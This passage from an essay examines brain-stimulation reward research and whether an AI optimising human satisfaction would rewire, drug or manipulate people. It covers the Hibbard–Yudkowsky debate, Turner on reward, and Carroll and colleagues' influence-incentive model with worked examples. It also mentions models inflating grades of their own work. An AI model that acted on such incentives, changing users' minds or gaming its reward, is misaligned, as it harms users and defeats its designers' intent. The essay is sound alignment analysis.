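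The duration of the current may matter as well as its strength. Other experiments on cats and rats in the 1950s suggested that, at some points in the hypothalamus, a current is rewarding when it starts but becomes unpleasant if it continues. Olds's apparatus cut the current off after half a second, so his rats received thousands of short bursts a day rather than sustained stimulation.

### Does a rat that keeps pressing enjoy it?

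Some evidence suggests that the current makes rats crave something rather than feel content. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat whose electrode made it eat also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current had produced the satisfaction that follows a meal, we would expect the rats to eat less. Hunger could also make the current more attractive. At one site, with a weak current, Olds's rat pressed three times as often on days when it hadn't eaten.

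*Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) linked self-stimulation at some brain sites to neurons that respond when a hungry animal sees or tastes food. But neuroscientists call anything an animal will work for a reward, so this link doesn't establish how the stimulation feels to the animal.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated the drive to get a reward, which he calls wanting, from the pleasure of having it, which he calls liking. He needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on effort, so he used facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. Rats make similar faces. An experimenter can put a drop of sugar solution straight into a rat's mouth and count the expressions, even if the rat wouldn't have gone to get the sugar itself.

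*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that removing the brain chemical dopamine abolished wanting in rats but left liking intact. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain's main reward-seeking areas never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued anything else, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as other rats did. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that doesn't act on dopamine could still increase their liking. Berridge had begun this work in the 1980s expecting to confirm that dopamine produces pleasure.

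Raising dopamine increased wanting but again did not change liking. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes an experiment in which a kind of electrode stimulation that promotes dopamine release made rats intensely eager to eat. Their faces showed no more pleasure than before when they tasted the food.

Studies of people point the same way. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want food, cocaine or heroin, but not how much they say they like them. L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, doesn't increase ratings of pleasure. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, but patients who seem indifferent to everything still give milkshakes normal ratings. According to Berridge, newer Parkinson's drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors have caused compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or hobbies in 15% or more of the patients who take them,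 apparently without making these activities more enjoyable.

Wanting can even occur without any feeling the person notices. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to affect their mood or heart rate. They insisted both buttons gave a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. An observer who measured their satisfaction by their choices would have concluded that they preferred the cocaine, though they reported no pleasure from either button.

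This evidence has gaps when applied to brain stimulation. Berridge's electrode experiment measured how much rats liked the taste of food while the current was on, so it doesn't show whether the current itself felt good. The best-known form of rewarding stimulation targets the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that it works largely without dopamine, and that fast, non-dopamine fibres carry most of the reward signal. If they are right, this stimulation could cause pleasure even if dopamine doesn't. Panagis, Vlachou and colleagues (2022) write in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Reward* that the idea that dopamine specifically serves motivation is still controversial.

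Compulsive pressing is therefore good evidence of wanting but poor evidence of intense pleasure. Unlike rats, people can settle the matter by describing what they feel.

### What did patients say and do?

In 1950, doctors at Tulane University in New Orleans began implanting electrodes in patients' brains. In *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, Baumeister (2000) counts about 100 patients over three decades. The first had schizophrenia, and the doctors later tried the treatment for many other conditions. Psychiatrist Robert Heath, who led the work, was especially interested in the septal region, an area near the front of the brain that scientists had linked to pleasure. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre brain implant experiment sought to cure homosexuality*, Heath claimed that stimulation could induce fear, rage, hilarity and sexual pleasure, and that septal stimulation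 could relieve depression and delusions, sometimes for a long time.

Heath also let patients control the current. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described two of them and concluded that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This result is important because the patients could say what they felt. Even in people, a high rate of pressing doesn't show that the stimulation is enjoyable.

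The Tulane doctors often used indefensible methods to obtain such evidence. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes another of their experiments from 1963, on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers gave him a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrode each one activated and the strength of the current. The article proposes criteria for mind control and uses this experiment as a clear example. In 1972 Heath used stimulation to try to make a 24-year-old gay man, known as B-19, have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) says that the man consented, but he had repeatedly been in hospital for suicidal depression, and it is doubtful how freely he could refuse his doctors.

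Baumeister notes that for almost twenty years newspapers and professional journals mostly praised the programme, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The ethical problems also weaken the findings, because the doctors who judged whether a patient felt pleasure had also chosen the site, switched on the current and hoped for a cure.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-documented case of compulsive self-stimulation in a person. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. According to another passage from the medical literature, quoted by Mind Hacks, she often ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but never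 led to orgasm.

When her use was at its worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. In the two years before the report, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing. Portenoy and colleagues found that the current also weakened the left side of her body, dulled sensation there, impaired her verbal abilities and raised her stress hormone levels.

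How satisfied she seems depends heavily on the measure. An AI that judged her satisfaction by what she chose from hour to hour would have placed her close to a maximal reward state, but by her own account she partly wanted to stop. Given her anxiety and inactivity, her mood was probably not near its upper limit, although nobody seems to have asked her to rate it moment by moment.

Other patients reported milder or briefer pleasures. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who found in 2005 that switching his implant on and off gave him a "morphine like" feeling that he grew fond of. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews attempts to relieve severe pain by stimulating the septal region that had interested Heath. In one group of 19 patients, 12 had partial relief, and stronger currents produced a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Another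 doctor observed flushing, tingling and nausea. People with severe pain have reason to welcome such a current even if it does little more than reduce the pain.

The clearest report of intense pleasure comes from epilepsy surgery, where surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to find where a patient's seizures start. Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013), in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, describe a patient in whom stimulation on either side of the brain produced the ecstasy of orgasm by itself. They call it the first such case. A current can therefore produce very intense pleasure in at least one person, but a brief test can't show how long the pleasure would last or how it would feel after a thousand repetitions.

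Longer-lasting effects on mood have come from treating depression. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that continuous stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle brings rapid and lasting improvement to many patients whose depression has resisted other treatments. This is the nearest thing to evidence that stimulation can keep a person's mood higher for a long time. But these patients were severely depressed to begin with, and relieving their depression is very different from producing permanent euphoria. The treatment may restore a normal capacity for pleasure but be unable to raise it above normal.

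### Do the effects of drugs and electricity wear off?

The same question about how long an effect lasts applies to drugs, which far more people have tried. Tolerance is a decrease in a drug's effect with repeated use. In one well-known theory of tolerance, the drug sets off a pleasant process in the brain, and the brain responds with an unpleasant one that restores the balance. With repeated use, the pleasant process stays the same while the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer, so each dose gives the user less pleasure and leaves them feeling worse when it wears off.

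On this theory, drugs are a poor route to a maximal reward state, because the brain counteracts their effects more strongly the more often they are used. But researchers disagree about how far pleasure declines. Robinson and Berridge quote a 2016 article by the psychiatrist Nora Volkow and her colleagues, who say that addicted people no longer feel the euphoria they felt at first. Robinson and Berridge also cite a study of people with alcohol use disorder who still enjoyed drinking and had no significant withdrawal symptoms.

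Robinson and Berridge stress a change in the other direction. Repeated drug use, especially in binges separated by pauses, can make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This sensitisation can last for months or years after a person stops. It increases wanting without increasing liking, so a former user may crave a drug intensely while expecting little pleasure from it. Susceptibility varies a great deal, and only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted to it.

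Electrical stimulation of the brain seems to lose less of its appeal with use than a drug to which the user develops tolerance. One of Olds's rats responded the same way to the same currents every day for eight months. Stimulation can also become more attractive with use. *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* describes an experiment by Urstadt and Berridge, who used light instead of electricity to activate neurons in chosen parts of rats' hypothalamus. In the part where this worked best, repeated stimulation made the rats more willing to stimulate themselves. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, suggest that some kinds of brain stimulation and some drugs may lack the satiety phase that normally ends a bout of pleasure.

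All of these animal results measure how hard rats work, so they show that wanting can persist but don't show whether pleasure does. The woman with the thalamic electrode kept wanting the current for years and was always trying to get more out of the device. Her pleasure may have faded, or she may never have found the current strong enough.

The theory that happiness is a prediction error gives one reason why direct stimulation might escape adaptation. When an assistant arranges evenings worth 10, its user learns to expect them and the error shrinks to zero. Now suppose a device holds the error signal itself at +5 every evening, whatever happens. If her expectation still rises by half of each error, it goes up by 2.5 an evening. Starting from 5, it reaches 10 after two evenings and 75 after four weeks, although no evening can be worth more than 10. Learning can't remove an error that doesn't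 depend on what she expects, so by this definition she could stay happy for as long as the device ran. If someone switched it off after four weeks, even an evening worth 10 would produce an error of 10 − 75 = −65.

A real brain would presumably stop learning, or stop responding to the signal, long before that. The calculation still shows why a device that prevented adaptation might also create a powerful dependence. She would learn to value the evenings with the device far more than they were worth.

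### Which obstacles could a more capable system overcome?

Rats can be in a lasting state of intense wanting, and the 1986 case suggests that people can too. Nobody has demonstrated a lasting state of maximal pleasure in any animal or person. To produce one, an AI would have to solve several problems, only some of which look like fixed limits of biology.

Sleep limits how long the state can last without a break, but this isn't a serious obstacle, since a maximal reward state requires only that a person's waking moments stay near maximum reward. A capable AI could largely manage the neglect of food, hygiene and family, at least well enough to keep the person alive. It could also deliver the stimulation automatically, so the person wouldn't need to press a pedal or turn a dial.

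Pallikaras and Shizgal describe the reward from stimulation as levelling off as the current gets stronger. This ceiling doesn't prevent a brain from being kept in a state of maximal reward either, because an optimiser only needs to reach the ceiling and hold the brain there.

Stimulating the brain precisely looks like an engineering problem. Olds estimated that a current of 50 microamperes affects a region about a millimetre across, which in a rat's brain can include sites for several different drives. This imprecision may also explain some of the side effects in patients. Light can already activate chosen groups of neurons in rats, and a more capable system could presumably develop finer tools for people.

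Producing pleasure is harder than producing desire. Berridge describes the brain's circuitry for wanting as large and robust. Liking depends on a few small "hotspots" scattered across the brain, which work together as a network and are easily disrupted. An AI would have to find these spots in each person and activate them in the right combination. Better maps and instruments might be enough to make that possible, but nobody has shown that the network would keep producing pleasure if it were activated all day.

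Adaptation within the brain could make a state of maximal reward hard to maintain. When a drug keeps dopamine levels high, neurons can reduce their number of dopamine receptors. An AI that understood this process well enough might be able to block it, or switch between sites in the brain before any of them adapted. But the brain may adapt in many places at once, and blocking all of these changes could damage abilities the person needs, including the ability to learn.

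The biggest uncertainty is whether pleasure can be constant. The man with Parkinson's disease got his pleasant feeling by switching his implant on and off, and some animals that seek the start of a current try to escape it if it continues. If pleasure depends on change, no steady signal could sustain it, however precise, and an AI would have to keep alternating between better and worse moments, which would hold a person's average pleasure below the maximum. If a steady signal can produce constant pleasure, the remaining obstacles are mostly technical.

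An AI that optimised something other than pleasure would face different problems. To raise life evaluation, it would have to change how a person judges her life, and someone who spends all day with a stimulator might still judge her life a failure. An AI that maximised expressed approval could succeed without finding the hotspots for liking, by making a person want the device so much that she gave it a 10 every evening to keep it switched on.

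## Would an AI that understands happiness still choose the shortcut?

Many people doubt that an AI would have a reason to keep a brain in constant pleasure, even if it had the technical means. If someone asks a machine to make people happy and it puts electrodes in their heads, it seems to have misunderstood, and a machine clever enough to do the surgery should be clever enough to understand the request. Researchers have argued over this objection since 2003, at first about whether an AI could learn what happiness is, and later about whether knowing it would change what the AI does.

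### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

The dispute goes back to Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard wanted machines to love people rather than follow fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness, then build this recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and its predictions would count as reward too. Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested that it should value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

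Hibbard (2003) turned this idea into a draft regulation in a May 2003 mailing-list thread called *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed at 10^15 operations per second, would have to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), replied that a euphoria drug would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

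Hibbard answered the next day that only an unintelligent machine would behave like this. He argued that an intelligent one predicts the long-term effects of its actions, so it would learn to associate happiness with a loving family, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which starts from warmth, milk and smiles and grows into something much richer. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

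Hibbard's example of his wife supports his argument less than it seems to. He presumably rejects the tape recording because he cares about her as well as the sound. If he wanted only the sound, a recording would be enough, and knowing how happy marriages work wouldn't give him a reason to prefer hearing it from her.

Earlier that week, Hibbard had described human insatiability as an advantage of his proposal, because a machine that served people's happiness could always find a use for more intelligence. But the same insatiability could give manipulation a permanent advantage over honest service. Hibbard also expected his machines to change people to some extent. For example, they would discover that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones, and so promote tolerance.

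In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* replies that telling two pictures apart is different from sorting them into the categories people want. With only three pixels, each black or white, there are 2³ = 8 possible pictures and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels six of the pictures, 2² = 4 ways of sorting still fit the labels, differing only on the other two pictures. At 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that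 power. No feasible set of examples can single out one of these. How a system sorts a new picture therefore depends on which rules its learning method favours, as well as on the examples.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He says he never found the story's original source, so it is better as an explanation than as evidence. His logical point doesn't depend on the story. An AI in training can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would think to label one as a bad example until it was too late.

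In a second exchange, in June 2006, Hibbard (2006) dropped the idea of a fixed, built-in recogniser. He proposed instead that the machine keep relearning what counts as happiness, with agreement with people as its reward for learning this correctly. Almost everyone agrees that a smiley face isn't a human being, so the machine would learn this too. He also proposed treating a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that the machine would have no reason to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky objected that the agreement signal could fail in the same way, since the AI could build molecular loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

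The most serious objection applies even if the AI makes no mistakes in sorting. Yudkowsky points out that an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, said the same about happiness, arguing that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the AI should aim for long-term life satisfaction, and that few people would consider someone whose pleasure centres were always on to be satisfied with life. He asked why an AI that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they clearly wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI would care only about what makes them happy.

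### Hibbard changes his mind

Hibbard's standard of long-term satisfaction rules out the electrodes if the judges are people whom the AI has not altered. But he also wanted the machine to keep learning from people as they changed, and an AI that altered everyone would alter the judges too. He accepted this problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he applies the warning about altering people to his own 2001 proposal. He illustrates it with an AI that performs brain surgery on a person so that it earns its reward whether or not it helps him.

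His solution is to judge a possible future by people's present values, not by the values they would have in that future. Suppose an assistant is choosing between honest service and surgery. After a year of honest service, its user would rate her life 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. After surgery, she would rate it 1, so an assistant that maximises her later rating would choose surgery. But suppose she could see both futures today, and rated honest service 0.7 and surgery 0.05. An assistant that used these ratings instead would choose honest service, and would gain nothing by changing what she will say later. Hibbard's AI would obtain such ratings from a detailed model of each person, which would explore a simulation of the future and score it.

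This removes the direct incentive to change someone's standards, but the AI could end up serving outdated values. Hibbard says that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values, just as nobody today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore has the AI relearn people's values regularly. Each time, it would also learn any changes it had accidentally caused in those values since the last update, and would treat the result as what people now want.

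### Perverse instantiation and the Maverick Nanny

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about one proposal, but the problem is more general. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a programmer who has to express the goal of promoting happiness as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. If the highest-scoring outcome isn't what the programmer had in mind, the result is perverse instantiation. Adding exceptions is unlikely to prevent this, because each exception rules out one shortcut and the AI then looks for another. *Happiness maximizer*, a short entry by Yudkowsky and others, describes a similar sequence of proposals, from smiley faces to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness" and finally an instruction to do what the programmer means.

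An AI that maximised preference fulfilment instead of pleasure might still take the shortcut. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest that an AI told to satisfy people's desires could do better by rewiring them to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia. They give two reasons, neither of which depends on satisfaction fading with time. A person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no possible world would satisfy them all. Different people's preferences also conflict, so satisfying one person can mean disappointing another.

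The best-known objection comes from Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He calls his target the "Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip", after the psychologist Gary Marcus's suggestion that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous supply of dopamine. Loosemore argues that a machine capable of this must know that its concepts are vague, that it often has to cut its reasoning short, and that its design may contain errors. Its programmers then tell it that the plan for the drip results from such an error. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as certain despite knowing that they could be wrong. Loosemore says that a machine that ignored such an obvious contradiction would surely have ignored others, and so could never have become superintelligent.

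The dopamine drip is a good test of this argument because the plan rests on a factual mistake. Berridge's experiments suggest that dopamine increases wanting but not pleasure. A nanny designed to maximise pleasure should therefore drop the plan once it understood the evidence, so Loosemore is right that intelligence would help here. But the nanny would then look for something that does produce pleasure, such as stimulating the brain's hotspots for liking. Better knowledge of the brain would make the shortcut more effective without giving the nanny a reason to abandon it.

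The programmers' complaint is a different kind of evidence. The nanny can learn from it what they meant, but if the nanny's goal is to produce pleasure, what they meant doesn't affect whether the plan will succeed. *Superintelligence 12* replies on Bostrom's behalf that the AI knows what people meant, but its goal is to make them smile. An early comment on Loosemore's essay makes the point with a hypothetical coding example, in which programmers define benevolence by a formula called B001 when they would have preferred another, B002. An AI that maximises B001 can work out that they made a mistake, but switching to B002 would lower its score on B001.

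Yudkowsky had already pointed out in 2006 that "the AI *is* the code", so it could object to its own goal only if some part of the program made it do so. He explained that people find this hard to accept because they imagine an AI that reads its program as instructions and hands them back if they look wrong.

Loosemore's claim that the flaw would have crippled the machine long before it became dangerous also depends on the kind of flaw. *Superintelligence 12* compares a satnav with crossed wires, which probably won't work at all, to one given the wrong address, which will guide the driver very accurately to the wrong place. An AI with a badly chosen goal is like the satnav with the wrong address, and could keep getting more capable.

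These replies rely on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and gives little indication of which ones people will build. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, also separates intelligence from goals, but he concludes that a very intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. Intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal or a bad one, so how designers build and train the machine matters a great deal.

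Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. He says that programmers could simply require the AI to check with them before acting. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea and warned that an AI that maximised its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't first ask whether they minded. If the AI's goal is to maximise approval, rewiring the programmers could be the best way to do so. But if every action needs approval in advance, the AI would have to ask before rewiring them, and they would refuse. This requirement would be much weaker protection against influence that the AI doesn't recognise as needing permission, such as presenting each plan in its most attractive light.

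### The argument step by step

The argument that an AI would take the shortcut even if it understood happiness has five premises:

1. The designers reward the AI according to a measure of people's satisfaction, such as their smiles, pleasure or ratings.
2. Acting on people's brains, expectations or preferences can score higher on this measure than improving their lives.
3. The AI can find such an action and carry it out.
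4. The AI chooses actions by how they score on the measure, even if it knows that its designers meant something else.
5. No other goal, rule or safeguard outweighs the higher score.

In 2003 and 2006, Hibbard rejected the second premise, that surgery would score higher than the best honest service. He thought that if a machine measured happiness as people understand it, drugged or rewired people would score badly. By 2014 he accepted that the premise held for his original design, and he changed the measure so that it would no longer hold. Insatiability would support the premise but isn't required, because surgery doesn't have to produce perfect or permanent bliss to score higher.

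Loosemore rejects the fourth premise because he thinks an intelligent machine would treat its designers' protests as evidence that it had made an error. The reply about B001 and B002 is convincing for a machine that maximises a single formula, but Loosemore doubts such a machine could ever become intelligent. He expects successful AI to resemble the human brain, in which a huge number of weak constraints influence each decision and no single one is decisive. If he is right, the fifth premise is also doubtful, because many other considerations could count against the drip.

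An AI that wants to do what people mean would make the fourth premise false, but only if people mean something coherent. *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (Häggström, 2014) describes how they might not. Nearly everyone rejects a future of permanent electrodes, Häggström says, because it would leave them nothing to strive for. So they choose a future in which something is still missing. But a future in which they have that thing must be better, or it wouldn't be worth striving for, and a future with the next missing thing must be better still. If each improvement leads to another, the series might end at the electrodes they rejected. Häggström isn't sure how serious this problem is. One of his readers replied that choosing a goal, struggling and succeeding might together be what is good for people, in which case removing every struggle would not be an improvement.

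### What language models know and what training rewards

Current language models have largely settled the original disagreement over whether a machine can learn what people mean by happiness. If a user asks one whether drugging everybody would fulfil a request to make people happy, it can explain why it wouldn't. It learned this from human writing, which includes many discussions of this example. Hibbard was right that a learning system could pick up the human consensus. People have now written about molecular smiley faces too, but Yudkowsky's worry about new cases still applies to situations that nobody has written about.

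A model won't necessarily act on this knowledge. Training on text teaches it to predict what people would write, and further training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the nursing student wants another night off before her exam. A model may be able to predict that she will regret it, and may say so if a friend of hers asks. But it may still tell her to take the night off if answers like that have earned approval in training.

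We can't tell from older versions of the argument whether this will happen, because they assume a machine with an explicit goal. Muehlhauser and Helm say they mean a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world, not the reinforcement-learning agents of their time. Developers don't write such a function into a language model. They choose what to reward, and the model's goals, if it has any, result from training. Whether the fourth premise is true of a language model is therefore an empirical question.

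### Do trained systems pursue reward itself?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system doesn't necessarily come to want whatever its trainers reward. He gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in her brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the meal, such as thinking it would be fun to see friends, more likely to occur again. She can go out for pizza again because she likes her friends, without ever having reward as her goal.

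The mathematics of a common kind of training works in the same way. In a policy-gradient method, the system tries an action and then changes its settings by

learning rate × reward × slope of log p,

where p is the probability that it gave to the action it took, and the slope shows which changes to its settings would raise p fastest. Suppose an agent can tell a joke or stay silent, and at first does each half the time. It tells a joke, its trainer smiles, and it receives a reward of 1. In the simplest version, with a learning rate of 1, this single smile raises the probability of a joke from 50% to about 73%. The reward determines how large the change is, but the agent doesn't need to know that the reward exists, or to care about it.

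Such a method can directly reinforce only what the agent has tried. If the agent has never had access to a euphoria drug, training has not directly reinforced using one. According to Turner, an agent rewarded for making its trainer smile may develop habits such as telling jokes when people are around, without any desire to paralyse anyone's face into a smile.

An agent that plans would behave differently. Suppose it has learned to predict how much its trainer will smile after each possible action, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It predicts 0.7 for a joke and 1 for the drug, so it uses the drug at the first chance, although nobody has rewarded it for doing so. Turner limits his argument to methods without this kind of planning. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's opposing view that a broad range of reinforcement-learning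 algorithms do optimise reward.

Turner's argument therefore offers little reassurance about Hibbard's design, which started the dispute. Hibbard wanted machines to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as reward, and the AI in his 2014 book calculates the expected value of every available action and takes the best one. Microsoft researchers have built a small-scale system resembling his original idea. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft proposes AI that improves when you smile*, it predicts how much people would smile as an agent explores its surroundings, and steers the agent towards actions with better predicted responses. This is harmless in an agent that can only explore, but would be much less safe in one that could prescribe drugs.

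Language models don't clearly fit either of these cases. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which fits Turner's argument, but the models can also reason in words about the consequences of actions they have never taken. A model that knows how its trainers score it could include the score in its plans. Whether it will depends on the kind of goal that training produces.

A system trained on thousands of different tasks can't easily store a separate habit for each, which is one reason to expect it to develop a goal close to reward. A general ability to solve problems, combined with a simple goal such as getting a high score, might take up less of the network and work on every task. But habits form early, before the system understands where its reward comes from, and if they already earn most of the available reward, there is little pressure to replace them. Nor has anyone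 shown that training is more likely to produce a planner with one simple goal than a bundle of useful habits. A system could also end up with a goal that is close to reward but not identical to it, such as making its trainer laugh. That goal could be pleasant in a weak system but dangerous in one that could use any means to produce laughter.

The inflated grades that Africa and Ting's language models gave their own work fit both accounts. A model that pursued reward would inflate its grades, but so would one that did not, because each high grade it happened to write led to a large reward, which made it more likely to write another. One could distinguish the two by training a model in this way and then telling it that low grades now earn more reward. A model that pursued reward should switch at once, while one that had only formed a habit would keep writing high grades until further training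 changed its behaviour.

A system that has no desire for reward can still learn to manipulate people if it gets enough practice. The news recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated had no understanding of politics or human minds, yet it learned to harden its users' views. Turner's argument gives reason to doubt that a system that acts on trained habits would suddenly use electrodes or drugs, which it has never tried. The argument is much weaker for flattery, or for gradually lowering what a user expects, because an assistant that talks to millions of people can try these thousands of times a day and be rewarded whenever they work.

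## When does optimisation favour changing the person?

Suppose an AI chooses its actions by how satisfied people will be with the results. It can gain by changing the people themselves, even if they hate the change at first, as long as they give higher scores afterwards and the AI looks far enough ahead for those scores to outweigh the early loss. The more people's satisfaction with honest service fades, the sooner the higher scores outweigh that loss.

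### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and four colleagues, models this choice mathematically. In the standard model of a learning system, a fixed reward R(s, a) scores each action a in each world state s. Carroll's team adds a cognitive state θ, which is everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate an action, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R(s, a; θ), so the same person can score the same action differently at different times, and the AI can raise its total reward by changing θ as well as by changing the world.

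In the paper's main example, Bob is not ordinarily a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he believes them by the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step, even if he was a believer before. Ordinary Bob scores exposure to the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes them, he scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100.

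Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at first, because ordinary Bob is still the one scoring, and 100 at each later step. After two steps, showing him the theories has earned 0 in total, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. After three, it has earned 100, compared with 30. An AI that looks at least three steps ahead therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one. Ordinary Bob would want the AI never to show him the theories, even if he somehow came to believe them.

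Carroll's team says that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. In symbols, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀) for every optimal policy π*, where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The incentive exists even if the best policy changes people only as a side effect, without any intention to influence them.

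Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly the same objective as Bob's AI, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The simulated news recommender that hardened its users' political views is an example.

### How far ahead must the AI look?

Carroll's team proves a general version of this result, Theorem 1, for a simplified world. The world has a finite number of situations and no chance events. The person has two possible cognitive states, and can't go back once the AI has changed them. Let r̄(changed) be the highest long-run average score per step that the AI can get from the changed person, and r̄(unchanged) the highest it can get without ever changing them. The theorem is that if

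r̄(changed) > r̄(unchanged),

then an AI that adds up scores as they occur has an influence incentive whenever its horizon is long enough.

The AI takes a one-time loss of reward to change the person, then gains about g = r̄(changed) − r̄(unchanged) at every step. Over H steps the gain is about gH, which must eventually exceed that loss, however large. Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem because he recovers if the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar.

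Fading satisfaction widens the gap g, because honest service then yields less. In an invented example, a user's satisfaction with her assistant's service settles at 5 points a week once she has adapted to it. A direct intervention, such as a brain implant, would score −20 points in its first week and 10 points in each later week. Over n weeks, the service yields 5n points and the intervention yields 10(n − 1) − 20, or 10n − 30. Both reach 30 points after six weeks, and the intervention is ahead from week 7. If her satisfaction with the service had stayed at 8 points a week, the intervention would be ahead only from week 16.

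An AI may instead have no fixed horizon and apply a discount factor γ to each further week. If the service earns s points a week, the intervention is better when γ exceeds (s + 20)/30.

| Weekly satisfaction with honest service | Intervention is ahead from | Discount factor above which the AI intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | week 7 | 0.83 |
| 8 | week 16 | 0.93 |
| 9 | week 31 | 0.97 |
| 10 | never | none |

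Fading therefore strengthens the incentive to change the user, but a patient enough AI would still gain by changing a user whose satisfaction stayed at 9 forever. The incentive should be weaker for measures that fade less. The Swedish lottery winners' life evaluations stayed higher for many years, so an AI that maximised life evaluation would have less to gain from an implant than one that maximised a pleasure that fades faster.

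The benefits of the intervention can also fade. Suppose the implant gives the user 10 points a week for four weeks after the first, and then only 5. Compared with service at 5 points a week, the AI loses 25 points in the first week, regains 20 over the next four, and never makes up the rest. Carroll's team gives a similar example, in which the AI must commit to a choice at the start. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. It therefore matters a great deal whether the brain adapts to direct stimulation, which nobody has settled for pleasure.

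### A different shortcut for each measure

The model applies to any measure of satisfaction, but the easiest way to change a person depends on which one the AI is trying to raise.

| What the AI maximises | Likely shortcut | Why the score rises | What might prevent it |
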